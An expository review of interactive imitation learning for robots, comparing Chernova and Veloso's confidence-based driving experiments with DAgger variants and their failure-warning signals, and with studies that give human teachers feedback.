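The distance threshold is three times the average distance between nearest neighbours in the data, and it catches the gap inside a ring of examples, where confidence is misleading. Suppose 40 examples of one action are evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 10 cm. A classifier that models the action as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud centred on the average of the examples, is most confident at the centre of the circle, where there are no examples. Neighbouring examples are about 1.6 cm apart, so the distance threshold is 4.7 cm. The centre is 10 cm from every example, so the robot asks for help there. With 18 examples or fewer, however, three times the spacing exceeds the radius, and neither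 test would trigger a request at the centre.

The confidence threshold is meant to catch states where examples of different actions overlap. To set it, the program trains the classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The threshold for each decision boundary is the average confidence of the mistakes made there. If the classifier made three mistakes at one boundary, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the threshold would be 0.6. A new state like the third mistake would exceed the threshold, and the robot would act wrongly without asking. If the classifier made no mistakes on the test data, the threshold would be zero and low confidence would hardly ever trigger a request.

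Earlier systems used a single hand-chosen threshold for all boundaries. Chernova and Veloso describe two actions whose examples the classifier separates perfectly. A fixed threshold still marked 28 per cent of those examples as uncertain, so the robot would have asked many unnecessary questions.

The teacher's corrections address mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence, which requests can't prevent. Whenever the robot acts on its own, the program stores the state in which it chose the action. If the teacher objects while the action is under way, the program pairs the corrected label with that stored state. A teacher who sees the car coming too close to the one ahead can then indicate that it should have changed lanes a moment earlier.

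### Five ways to train a simulated driver

The task was to drive on a busy highway with three traffic lanes and a shoulder on each side. The learner's car travelled at a constant 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph, so it had to keep changing lanes. It could stay in its lane, move left or move right. Its state consisted of its current lane and the distance to the nearest car in each traffic lane, with some noise added to the distances.

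All five methods started from the same 300 examples, about a minute of driving by the teacher. Chernova and Veloso tested each policy for 1,000 time steps on a stretch of traffic not used in its training. The collision rate is the share of those steps in which the car was touching another car. A car that always drove straight ahead in the middle lane would have a collision rate of 30 per cent.

| Who chose the examples | Examples in total | Examples after the first 300 | Final collision rate |
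|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, anticipating what the policy needed | 1,300 | 1,000 | 2.7% |
| Learner, with one threshold | 1,008 | 708 | 3.8% |
| Learner, with several thresholds | 504 | 204 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, only correcting mistakes | 547 | 247 | 0% |
| Learner asking and teacher correcting | 703 | 403 | 0% |

The totals count the examples used by the end of each training session, and the sessions ended for different reasons. A learner that chose its own examples finished when it stopped requesting them. The teacher who had to anticipate which examples the policy needed had no such signal and continued until she saw little further improvement. But her policy also drove worse after a similar number of examples. After 500 examples, it mostly drove on the empty left shoulder, and after 600 it had moved to the centre lane and was in contact with other cars 38.8 per cent of the time. After 504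 examples, the learner with several thresholds drove much like the teacher.

The same person chose all the examples in the first and fourth rows, and she needed about a quarter as many new ones when she could respond to mistakes instead of predicting them, so the results don't show that people choose examples badly. Some of this difference may be due to the speed of the simulator, which ran at two frames per second instead of five to give her time to make corrections.

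Neither version of the learner that relied only on its own requests eliminated collisions. Most of the remaining collisions happened when the car changed lanes too close to another car and touched its bumper. By then the classifier was confident enough to act without asking, so more practice would not have produced more requests, but corrections eliminated these last collisions.

Of the two methods that reached zero, correcting alone needed fewer examples but led to more collisions during training, 278 against 188 for the combination. The combination used 156 more examples, or about 1.7 for each collision avoided. Many of the extra examples came from requests in states where the policy would have chosen the right action anyway. They are not worth collecting to avoid collisions in a simulator, but they would be well worth it with a real car. Correcting alone also requires the teacher's constant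 attention.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one teacher, and she had co-written the paper. She knew how the classifier worked and what kinds of examples it needed, which most teachers would not. She may also have become better at the task as she moved from one method to the next. Chernova and Veloso acknowledge that studies with more people, particularly non-programmers, were still needed.

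The differences in collision rate are also small in absolute terms. Over a thousand steps, or 200 seconds of driving, rates of 1.9 and 2.7 per cent amount to 19 and 27 steps of contact. The paper gives no spread across repeated training sessions, so the ranking of the three methods that still had collisions is uncertain. Chernova and Veloso tried several single thresholds by hand and used the best one, which if anything favours that method. The larger differences in the number of examples are more convincing, although they too come from one person's training sessions.

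### Why the learner and the teacher find different gaps

In her doctoral thesis, *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, Chernova (2009) attributes the difference to what the teacher and learner can each perceive and how they represent the task. In the driving simulator, the teacher saw the whole road and could judge how fast the other cars were moving, while the learner's four numbers included no speeds and only one car per lane. Two scenes that looked different to the teacher could therefore be the same state to the learner, making an example from the second redundant. The teacher also could not see which combinations of distances were still missing from the data.

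A teacher who chooses examples by anticipating situations also has to recreate them. Chernova points out that this is difficult when the situation is rare, the sensors are noisy and the surroundings keep changing. A robot that asks for help is already in the relevant state, and a correction applies to a state it has just been in.

On the other hand, the learner has no information about the task beyond its examples. It can measure how far a state is from them, but it can't detect when a confident choice is wrong. The teacher can see a collision coming without knowing anything about the classifier. The timing of the examples in the combined method fits this difference. The learner's requests supplied 83 per cent of the examples overall, mostly in the first few minutes, when nearly everything was unfamiliar. Of the last 100 examples, 73 per cent were the teacher's corrections.

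An interface can close some of the gap between what the teacher and the robot perceive. For her physical robots, Chernova built a screen that showed the teacher the state as the robot received it, including data sent by other robots. A bar turned red when the robot was waiting for help, and the screen displayed the classifier's preferred action as a suggestion. Because each robot paused when it was uncertain, one person could teach as many as seven at once.

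### The same number of labels in different places

The driving experiment did not limit how many examples each method could use. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) instead compared policies trained on equal numbers of labels. A simulated robot arm had to push objects aside until a gripper could reach one target among eleven. At each step, the policy chose one of 16 short movements. The arm often blocked the camera's view of the objects it was moving, so the policy had to act on incomplete information.

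The teacher was another policy, which Boyalakuntla and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for successful behaviour) and then frozen. It received the exact position of every object, including the hidden ones, and succeeded in 96.7 per cent of the test scenes. Each label consisted of the teacher's probabilities for all 16 movements.

In one condition, the teacher controlled the arm and labelled the states it reached itself. In the other, the learner controlled the arm and the teacher labelled the states that the learner reached. The success rates are averages over three training runs, tested on 511 new scenes:

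| Number of labels | Teacher-visited states | Learner-visited states |
|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| 111,555 | 78.8% | 90.7% |

The larger learner-visited set came from three rounds of DAgger. It also included the original 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs, which made up just under a quarter of the total.

Which states were labelled mattered more than how many labels there were. Quadrupling the labels on teacher-visited states raised success by 12.1 percentage points, while the same number of labels on learner-visited states raised it by 21.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 18.3 to 23.9). Most of DAgger's benefit came in its first round. The second and third rounds added 2.0 and 1.7 points, and both confidence intervals include zero.

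In the smaller comparison, an earlier learner had to reach those states before the teacher could label them, and the count of 26,373 leaves out any labels used to train that learner. Boyalakuntla and colleagues also do not explain how they selected the labels they used. The larger comparison counts the labels from every round, and its advantage of 11.9 points is still substantial.

The teacher in this experiment labelled every state the learner encountered, so nobody chose individual states. The experiment is therefore evidence about where examples should come from, but it does not show whether a person or a program would be better at choosing among the states a learner visits.

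Learner-visited states do not always have this advantage. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) used 100 random grid worlds in which a simulated robot, taught by an optimal program, had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares. Labels on learner-visited states worked better than the teacher's demonstrations when the learner was a simple linear classifier that could not represent the teacher's policy. When the learner was a decision tree up to 100 levels deep, it reached the teacher's performance at the same rate with either kind of data.

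The two results are compatible. The decision tree had the same information as its teacher and was flexible enough to copy the teacher. The learner in the cluttered scenes could not see everything its teacher saw, so it could not copy the teacher exactly, however flexible it was. Its mistakes then led to arrangements of objects that the teacher's own runs seldom produced. This fits the theoretical results on realizability, in which interaction helps most when the learner cannot represent the teacher's policy.

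Laskey and colleagues also built a task in which training on states the learner visited hurt its performance. A simulated object had to move to a goal, but it became four times as heavy if it entered an area beyond the goal. The teacher never entered that area, but the learner did, and the teacher's labels there followed a different rule. A single linear policy could not fit both rules. The learner eventually matched the teacher when trained on the teacher's own runs, but never did when trained on the teacher's labels for the learner's runs.

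### A person's timing and a planner's movements

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) separated the decision to step in from the skill of making the correction. In two simulated household tasks, a person watched the policy and decided when to take over and when to hand back control, while a motion-planning program produced the corrective movement. The same kind of program produced the full demonstrations, so differences in people's steering could not affect the result.

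Each starting policy received either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs with corrections. In the task of picking up and placing strawberries, the success rate rose from 53.2 to 55.6 per cent with the demonstrations and to 92.8 per cent with the corrections. In the other task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the success rate fell from 39.6 to 30.4 per cent with the demonstrations but rose to 90.0 per cent with the corrections.

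The number of runs was equal, but the corrected runs probably added less data because training used only the parts in which the person had taken over. The corrections also came in four rounds, with retraining after each, so the person could concentrate on whatever still went wrong. The experiment does not separate the effect of these rounds from the effect of stepping in at the right moment. The fall in the fridge task also calls for caution, because averaging over five sets of 50 test runs reduces chance variation in testing but not in training.

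As in the driving experiment, a person who could respond to visible failures chose useful examples. Ai and colleagues did not include a learner that asked for help, so their results cannot show whether the person's timing was better than a warning signal's.

### What an automatic teacher cannot show about people

The teacher in the cluttered scenes was automatic and answered instantly. At five seconds per label, a person would need about 37 hours to provide 26,373 labels. A person would also normally name only one movement, while the automatic teacher gave probabilities that showed how good each alternative was. The experiment therefore measures the value of correct labels on states the learner visited, but a person may not be able to supply those labels.

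Making an automatic teacher less reliable does not necessarily make it a good substitute for a person. In one version of the grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues replaced the teacher's labels with random ones 30 per cent of the time. The learner then needed more examples with both kinds of data, but it still matched the teacher's performance with either, and neither kind gained a clear advantage.

The two methods gave different results when ten students taught a physical robot to push one object away from a group. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations, steering the robot with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations for one policy, and for the other they watched 40 of the robot's own runs on video at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how it should have moved. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 40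 per cent for those trained partly on the video labels.

To find out why, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to steer the robot through five more runs and then label the same runs from video. The correlation between their steering and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement, where identical labels would have given 1. The labels were a poor record of what the students would have done. The robot's own runs also took it into awkward positions that needed more complicated movements, and the study doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

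This is consistent with the success of corrections in the driving experiment, because Chernova's teacher chose between three lane movements, while the students had to estimate the direction and size of a continuous movement without seeing its effect. Ten students and one task are also a small basis for a general comparison.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives another reason to test with people. Its simulated teachers made random errors, and their demonstrations earned average rewards close to those of real people. The simulated teachers averaged 13.1 and the people 12.3 in a task at a road intersection, and 26.6 and 30.3 in balancing a pole on a cart. But teachers with similar average rewards can make different mistakes. A person may hesitate at the same point in every run or always steer too far to one side, and a policy can learn these patterns, which random errors lack.

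## Tests of automatic signals that a policy is unreliable

Warning signals are meant to spare the teacher from watching the policy constantly. Chernova and Veloso's distance and confidence thresholds suit a policy that takes a few numbers as input and picks one of a few actions, but policies that take camera images as input and produce continuous movements need other signals.

Papers on these signals often merge two claims. The first is that the signal predicts failure, rising in runs that are about to fail and staying low in others. The second is that examples collected in response to the signal improve the policy more than the same amount of other data. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, an alarm that goes off once a cup has rolled off the table predicts failure perfectly, but by then the teacher has nothing useful to demonstrate.

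### How many requests are warranted

Suppose 5 per cent of the states a policy reaches lead to failure unless someone steps in, and a signal detects 80 per cent of these but also gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 states, 50 lead to failure and the signal detects 40 of them. The other 950 produce 95 false alarms. The teacher therefore receives 135 requests, and only 40 of them, about 30 per cent, are warranted.

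The share of warranted requests depends heavily on how often the policy fails. If half of all states led to failure, 89 per cent of the same signal's requests would be warranted. If only 1 per cent did, the figure would be 7 per cent. A signal that works well on a poor policy can therefore produce mostly unwarranted requests as the policy improves. Reducing false alarms also raises the share more than catching the remaining failures does. In the 5 per cent case, catching every failure would raise it only to 34 per cent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 46 per cent.

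One response, described in *ASkDAgger*, is to adjust the threshold during training to maintain a chosen share of failures caught, a chosen share of safe cases left alone, or a minimum success rate.

### Predicting where the policy departs from the teacher

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger to reduce the number of teacher labels that DAgger needs. Zhang and Cho trained a second network to predict whether the driving policy's steering would differ from the teacher's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. This network learned from states where the teacher's action was known, so it should predict a large difference in states similar to those where the policy had steered badly. When it predicted a large difference, the teacher took over, and only those states were added to the training data.

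Their test in a racing simulator compared the value of the examples by having SafeDAgger and ordinary DAgger each add 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 over three rounds. Ordinary DAgger drew its examples at random from up to 390,000 states per round. The SafeDAgger policy improved faster and drove the test tracks perfectly after the third round. However, the teacher's takeovers also changed which places the car reached, so the methods differed in more than how they selected examples. SafeDAgger's second network also needed its own labelled data.

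A predicted difference is also a crude measure of danger. A hand 2 cm off course is harmless in free space but can knock over a nearby glass.

### Disagreement within an ensemble and under dropout

An ensemble is a set of policies that learn the same task from different random samples of the data. Their answers are similar where examples are plentiful and diverge where examples are missing, because there each policy extrapolates differently.

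Suppose five copies of the policy choose how far along the table to move the robot's hand. For a cup at 72 cm, they might give 71, 72, 72, 72 and 73 cm, which has a variance of 0.4. For a cup at 20 cm, where there are no examples, they might give 20, 28, 35, 47 and 50 cm, which has a variance of about 128. The robot asks for help when the variance passes a threshold.

Dropout produces a similar spread from a single network by running it many times on the same state, with a different random selection of units switched off each time. If many examples support an action, the answers should stay close together. The spread also depends on how many units are switched off, so someone has to tune that number.

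*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) let the policy act only if enough of these answers fell close to the teacher's action. In a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, the policy and teacher together scored as well as the teacher alone, even when the policy's observations were noisy. The policy learned about as fast as with other versions of DAgger, so the signal made training safer there without making the examples noticeably more useful. But in a second task, steering a car out of a room, the policy learned best with this method.

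The same researchers then switched to ensembles. In a small test with eight known points on a curve, an ensemble's spread was closer than dropout's to that of a standard statistical model. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) compared a limit on this spread with a limit on the difference between the policy's action and the teacher's.

The first test compared the two limits on a simulated pendulum, letting the policy act in the same share of states under each. The limit on spread kept the policy near states with examples. The limit on difference also let it act in dangerous states where it happened to agree with the teacher. In HalfCheetah, the limit on spread produced a better policy for the same loss of performance during training.

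### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong action in a state where the policy's uncertainty is low. For example, all five copies might have learned never to move the hand past the 50 cm mark. With the cup at 20 cm, they would all output 50 cm, the variance would be zero, and the robot would not request help. Copies of the same type of network, fitted in the same way, can easily share this kind of error.

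More copies don't help if the fault is in the data they share. If a teacher always closes the gripper slightly too early, every copy learns to do the same. Copies that agree may also not be precise enough for the task. For example, they may agree to within 4 mm on where to put a peg when the hole allows an error of only 2 mm.

Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble method treats familiar situations as safe. This assumption fails in what they call bottlenecks, where even the teacher has to pass close to failure. Chernova's simulated driver made confident errors of this kind when changing lanes close to other cars. A signal needs some information about results to catch these errors.

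### ThriftyDAgger's novelty and risk scores

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, added such information to an ensemble. Their method computes two scores. Novelty is the variance of the ensemble's actions, averaged over the components of the movement. Risk is based on the estimated chance of completing the task:

Risk(*s*, *a*) = 1 − E[γ*ᵏ*]

Here *k* is the number of steps until the robot reaches the goal after taking action *a* in state *s*, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If the robot never reaches the goal, γ*ᵏ* counts as zero. A network learns the expected value of γ*ᵏ* from steps recorded by the robot and the person. Its estimate should be 1 at the goal and, everywhere else, γ times the estimate one step later. Risk therefore rises in familiar states from which earlier runs seldom reached the goal, such as when a ring is wedged against the side of a peg.

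The risk score rises with both the chance of failure and the number of steps left to success. With γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from certain success has a risk of 0.63, while a state with a 60 per cent chance of success in ten steps has a risk of only 0.46. The estimate is also unreliable in states unlike the recorded ones, so the method also needs the novelty score.

The supervisor sets a budget instead of choosing thresholds by hand. With a budget of 1 per cent, each threshold is set so that 1 per cent of the states visited so far exceed it. Either novelty or risk can trigger a request, so the total can exceed the budget. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests in 1.15 per cent of steps and risk in 0.79 per cent. The supervisor hands back control once the policy's action is close to the supervisor's own and risk has fallen below its median. This risk threshold is stricter than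 the one for taking over, so control does not keep switching back and forth.

In that experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every policy started from the same 30 demonstrations. The comparison included HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to step in, and LazyDAgger, which extends SafeDAgger to switch control less often (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021).

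| Method | Human actions per successful training run | Successes in 100 tests without help |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning with extra demonstrations | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 7.8 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 35.1 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 43.6 | 73 |

Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's requests were as informative as an expert's own choices. But its policy learned from more than twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger's, so its 16 extra successes may partly reflect the extra data. The amount of data can't explain the whole difference, because the version of ThriftyDAgger without novelty also used more human actions than HG-DAgger and did worse.

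The user study tested whether the requests make good use of people's time. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until they received a request for help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead. In sessions of equal length, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with either LazyDAgger or HG-DAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants also found 33.0 pairs with ThriftyDAgger, 20.9 with LazyDAgger and 17.7 with SafeDAgger.

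SafeDAgger interrupted the human supervisors 22.1 times per session, and ThriftyDAgger interrupted them 7.9 times. This is good evidence that the timing of requests can help one person supervise several robots, but the counts don't measure how much a policy learns from the examples.

The group also trained a surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 tests, the one trained with HG-DAgger in 10, and the one trained with behaviour cloning in none. The two interactive methods differed by only two successes, which is too small a difference to rank them.

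### Denoising loss when several actions are right

An ensemble can also raise a false alarm, for example at an obstacle that the teacher passes on either side. If three copies move the hand 10 cm left and two move it 10 cm right, the variance is 96, nearly as high as for the cup in the empty half of the table. *EnsembleDAgger* assumed that the teacher mostly does things one way. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds that a policy with several options can vary a lot from one moment to the next, which makes its failures more diverse and harder to detect.

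Diffusion policies can represent several options. During training, the program adds random noise to the teacher's movements, and the network learns to predict that noise. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a movement remains. Depending on the starting noise, the movement may be the detour to the left or to the right.

*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses the training error, called the denoising loss, as a warning signal. The program takes the movement the policy has just produced, adds fresh noise and measures the network's error, averaged over several hundred random draws. The network was trained on both detours, so its error should be low for either. In an unfamiliar state it was trained on neither, and the error tends to rise. The robot usually asks for help when the error exceeds 99 per cent of the errors on the training data, though in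 some tasks this must happen twice in a row. The signal still measures familiarity, so it can miss a confident mistake, and it works only with a diffusion policy whose internals are accessible.

Lee and colleagues trained policies to succeed about half the time and recorded 100 runs of each. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of failing runs in which the robot asked for help, followed by the percentage of successful runs in which it did not ask.

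| Simulated task | Denoising loss | Ensemble | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88 / 77 | 81 / 31 | 95 / 21 |
| Pushing a block, one teacher | 83 / 92 | 100 / 11 | 100 / 2 |
| Pushing a block, two teachers | 100 / 52 | 29 / 90 | 58 / 66 |

The two teachers turned the block in opposite directions, and the ensemble missed most failures when trained on data from both. Lee and colleagues suggest that disagreement was so common in the training data that the threshold was too high to detect unfamiliar states. All three methods used the same percentile for their thresholds, which may not be the best setting for each. In a fourth task, plugging in a charger, the accuracies reported for the two older methods are outside the range their other figures allow, so that part of the comparison contains an error.

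The researchers then retrained the policies, giving each method the same number of demonstrations. With camera images, the plugging policy succeeded in 84 per cent of tests when trained on Diff-DAgger's data, 49 per cent on ordinary demonstrations, 47 per cent on ThriftyDAgger's data and 37 per cent on the ensemble's.

Data chosen by the ensemble produced a worse policy than ordinary demonstrations in seven of eight simulated comparisons, and ThriftyDAgger's data produced a worse policy in six. Collecting examples in response to a warning signal therefore does not guarantee that they will be more useful. One possible reason for the worse results is that a correction starts partway through the task, so the same number of recordings may contain fewer actions.

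In the pushing task with one teacher, ThriftyDAgger was almost useless for predicting failure because it asked for help in nearly every successful run. Yet training on its examples raised success with camera images to 81 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for ordinary demonstrations.

### Judging what an action would achieve

A robot can be uncertain about which movement to make even when the task is not at risk, for example because there are many good ways to grasp a cup. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore compares predicted outcomes instead of movements. The robot samples ten possible movements from its policy, and a world model, a network that predicts future camera images, estimates what each would lead to. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, describes these outcomes in words and then picks either the one that fits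 the instruction or "none of the above".

The model is often overconfident in this choice, so the researchers calibrate it. They collect 80 pairs of a starting situation and an instruction, and mark the right answers at each stage of the task. For each pair, they note the lowest probability the model gave to any right answer. They set a cut-off that at least 69 of these 80 probabilities reach. During a task, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at or above the cut-off. This procedure, called conformal prediction, ensures that the robot keeps all the right answers at least 85 per cent of the time.

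Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the user asks the robot to put a cup "in a bin" and the model gives 0.48 to the left bin and 0.45 to the right, both are above the cut-off, so they remain and the robot asks which one the user meant. If only one movement remains, the robot makes that movement. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take over and correct it. The method therefore avoids collecting corrections when the problem is an ambiguous instruction.

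The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the 80 used for calibration and that the predicted images and descriptions are accurate. Those assumptions are least likely to hold in a weak region nobody anticipated. Still, calibration reduced confident errors in the cup task. When instructions were ambiguous, an uncalibrated version chose an action that failed in 8 of 20 trials, compared with 2 for the calibrated version.

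People controlled the robot for 6 per cent of the steps in this task with Yuan and colleagues' system, compared with 10 per cent with HG-DAgger and 16 per cent with EnsembleDAgger. After the researchers retrained the policies on equal numbers of corrections, their full system succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, compared with 21 for HG-DAgger and 18 for EnsembleDAgger.

Most of that lead came from outcome checking and questions to the user, which raised the original policy's successes from 14 trials to 30 before any retraining. The new corrections then added four successes, while HG-DAgger's corrections added seven to the original policy's 14. The full system had less room left to improve, so this doesn't show that its corrections were worse. But the comparison only supports the system as a whole and doesn't show that it chose better examples.

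### Reward-DAgger and visible progress

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) judges actions by their results. It uses Robometer-4B, a general reward model that estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the camera images and the instruction. Progress should fall or stall where the policy is weak, however confident the policy is. The signal doesn't use the policy's internals, so it doesn't need to be recalibrated after each round of training.

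The robot asks for help if either of two tests detects a problem. Both use Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of the progress estimates by size matches their order in time. The correlation is +1 if the estimates rise steadily, −1 if they fall steadily and about 0 if they have no trend.

- A short window of 75 estimates detects sudden losses, such as a dropped object. The correlation must be below −0.9, and progress must have fallen by at least 0.05 from its highest point in the window. A slide from 0.62 to 0.40 meets both conditions, but one from 0.620 to 0.616 meets only the first.
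- A long window of 225 estimates detects a robot that is stuck, for example because it keeps missing a grasp. Here a correlation below 0 is enough.

In the simulator, these windows last 3.75 and 11.25 seconds, and neither test can trigger a request until its window is full. A robot may therefore repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before asking for help. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this delay makes the method unsuitable where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse. If a task requires the robot to wait, the wait could also look like a stall.

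They tested failure detection on four simulated household tasks from the LIBERO-10 collection, with 150 test runs per task. They compared Reward-DAgger with ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger, another measure based on denoising, a failure predictor trained on the policy's internal features, and a measure of how unusual the camera images were. Each signal was scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failing runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. Reward-DAgger had the highest maximum score on every task, at least 0.96.

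This is a strong result, but the comparison somewhat favoured Reward-DAgger. Its researchers searched 3,600 combinations of settings for it and tried 43 values of a single threshold for each rival, although they always scored the settings on separate runs. Requests also came later at higher accuracy. In failing runs, the average request came after about 8 seconds at a balanced accuracy of 0.80, but after 12 to 18 seconds at 0.95. Even an accurate signal can make many unwarranted requests when failures are rare. If only 5 per cent of runs failed and a signal was right in 96 per cent of both failing and successful runs, 56 per cent of its requests would be warranted.

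Settings chosen on one task did not transfer reliably to others. When settings were chosen on three tasks and applied to the fourth, average accuracy did not fall, but requests came about 7 per cent later. Li and colleagues then used one configuration, chosen on four simulated tasks, for all their retraining experiments.

In the simulated retraining, a stronger policy acted as the teacher and supplied 3,000 steps of correction in each of three rounds. Reward-DAgger reached the highest final success rate on two of the four tasks and was competitive on the other two. For the real tasks, a person steered the arm and supplied 1,500 steps in each of two rounds. Each percentage below comes from 20 test runs.

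| Real task | Before retraining | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Over all 80 runs, success rose from 49 per cent to 64 per cent with Reward-DAgger, 55 per cent with Diff-DAgger and 53 per cent with ThriftyDAgger. Reward-DAgger's lead over Diff-DAgger is seven runs, which could easily be chance. The quality of the reward model may also matter. With a different reward model, success after retraining was 70 instead of 80 per cent in stacking and 25 instead of 40 per cent with the marker.

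Li and colleagues also measured return on human effort, which is the success rate of the robot and person together divided by one plus the share of runs in which the person takes over. For example, 90 per cent success with takeovers in 40 per cent of runs gives 0.9 / 1.4 = 0.64. Reward-DAgger had the highest value in 9 of 12 real-robot comparisons. When the robot asked for help in these comparisons, it counted as a success if a person judged that the situation was still recoverable.

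The experiments gave each method the same number of corrective steps, so the comparison between signals is fair. But they did not include a policy trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations, so they cannot show how much any signal improved on untargeted teaching.

### When the teacher should take over

Two signals can identify the same failing runs but produce different examples if they trigger at different times, because recording begins when the teacher takes over. Suppose a task takes 12 seconds and the policy is bad only at the grasp, between seconds 6 and 9. A teacher who takes over at second 2 and finishes the task records 10 seconds, 3 of which show the grasp. A teacher who takes over at second 6 records 6 seconds, including the same 3 seconds of grasping. With 30 seconds of teaching in total, the early takeovers yield 9 seconds of grasping and the later ones yield 15. A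 takeover at second 9 may miss the grasp.

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Its signal compares the policy's internal features with those from successful demonstrations and rises when the features vary in unfamiliar ways. After each takeover by the teacher, the program adjusts the threshold for requesting help. If the teacher begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the program lowers the threshold because the request probably came too late. If the teacher doesn't reverse the movement and the policy would have done much the same as the teacher, the program raises the threshold because the request probably came too early.

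The researchers tested TimelyDAgger on 11 simulated task variants in which they had changed an object or its position since the original training, so they knew where the policy lacked examples. When the methods used equal numbers of teacher actions, the timing of takeovers still affected how much the policies improved. TimelyDAgger's examples led to higher success than the other methods' examples in most settings, although its failure detection was only competitive with theirs.

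## Experiments that show human teachers what the robot has learned

With a warning signal, a program decides when the robot needs help. Another approach leaves that decision to the teacher but shows her what the policy can already do. For example, she might see a map of the table with a green dot wherever the arm would pick up the cup and a red dot wherever it would miss. Such a display might help her choose better examples while she can see it. It might also teach her something about the learner that she can still use without it, though this effect is harder to prove.

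### Scoring the teacher

To test a display of this kind, researchers need a score for the teacher as well as for the robot. Sena and Howard, in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, proposed two. Write *B* for the set of all cases in the task, *R* for the cases the robot can do after teaching, and *m* for the number of demonstrations. Then

efficacy = |*R* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|

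efficiency = efficacy / *m*

If *B* consists of 100 cup positions and the robot succeeds at 80 of them after eight demonstrations, efficacy is 80 per cent and efficiency is 10 per cent per demonstration. Anything the robot learns outside the task, such as picking up cups from a neighbouring table, does not affect either score.

Teachers can score higher on efficiency by stopping early. A teacher who gives two demonstrations and gets 40 positions right has an efficiency of 20 per cent, twice as high, even though her robot misses six cups in ten. Higher efficiency can therefore mean a more capable robot or just fewer demonstrations.

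Sena and Howard attribute poor teaching largely to the teacher's wrong belief about the learner. The teacher can't observe *R* directly, so she estimates it from the few runs she watches and her assumptions about robots. If she overestimates *R*, she stops too soon and leaves cases the robot has never seen and can't do. If she underestimates it, she adds demonstrations that change almost nothing.

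### A complete map of a small maze

The first experiment used a maze simple enough to map completely. Thirty people with no background in robotics or machine learning held a light robot arm by its tip and guided it from a 20 by 6 cm start zone past two obstacles to a small target. The robot had to learn to reach the target from anywhere in the start zone. Its learning method fits a statistical model of the movements relative to each landmark (the start, the target and the obstacles) and combines these models into a path from a new starting point. The method can generalise from a few demonstrations but can't improve by practising on its own.

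Everyone taught the robot under three conditions:

- With no feedback, they gave as many demonstrations as they thought necessary without seeing what the robot had learned.
- With the map, a display after each demonstration showed the robot's paths from 140 starting points, in green if they succeeded and red if they failed.
- With the map and rules, they also had to start each new demonstration within 4 cm of earlier successes and work towards the area with the most red.

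Median efficiency was 7.6 per cent without feedback, 13.4 per cent with the map and 14.0 per cent with the map and rules. The improvement from the map was statistically significant, but the further improvement from the rules was not. The paper reports the map's benefit as an improvement of about 180 per cent, but that figure is the ratio of the two medians, so the increase is about 76 per cent.

In this experiment, the robots performed better when people had feedback. Without it, people tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven of the 30 got reasonably good results. With the map as feedback, everyone came close to full efficacy.

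The main doubt is that practice may explain some of the improvement if everyone started without feedback. The same 30 people worked through all the conditions, and Sena and Howard don't report varying the order. In their next experiment, people did not generally improve over three sessions, which makes a large practice effect less likely, but the task was different.

### Choosing a few tests when each one is slow

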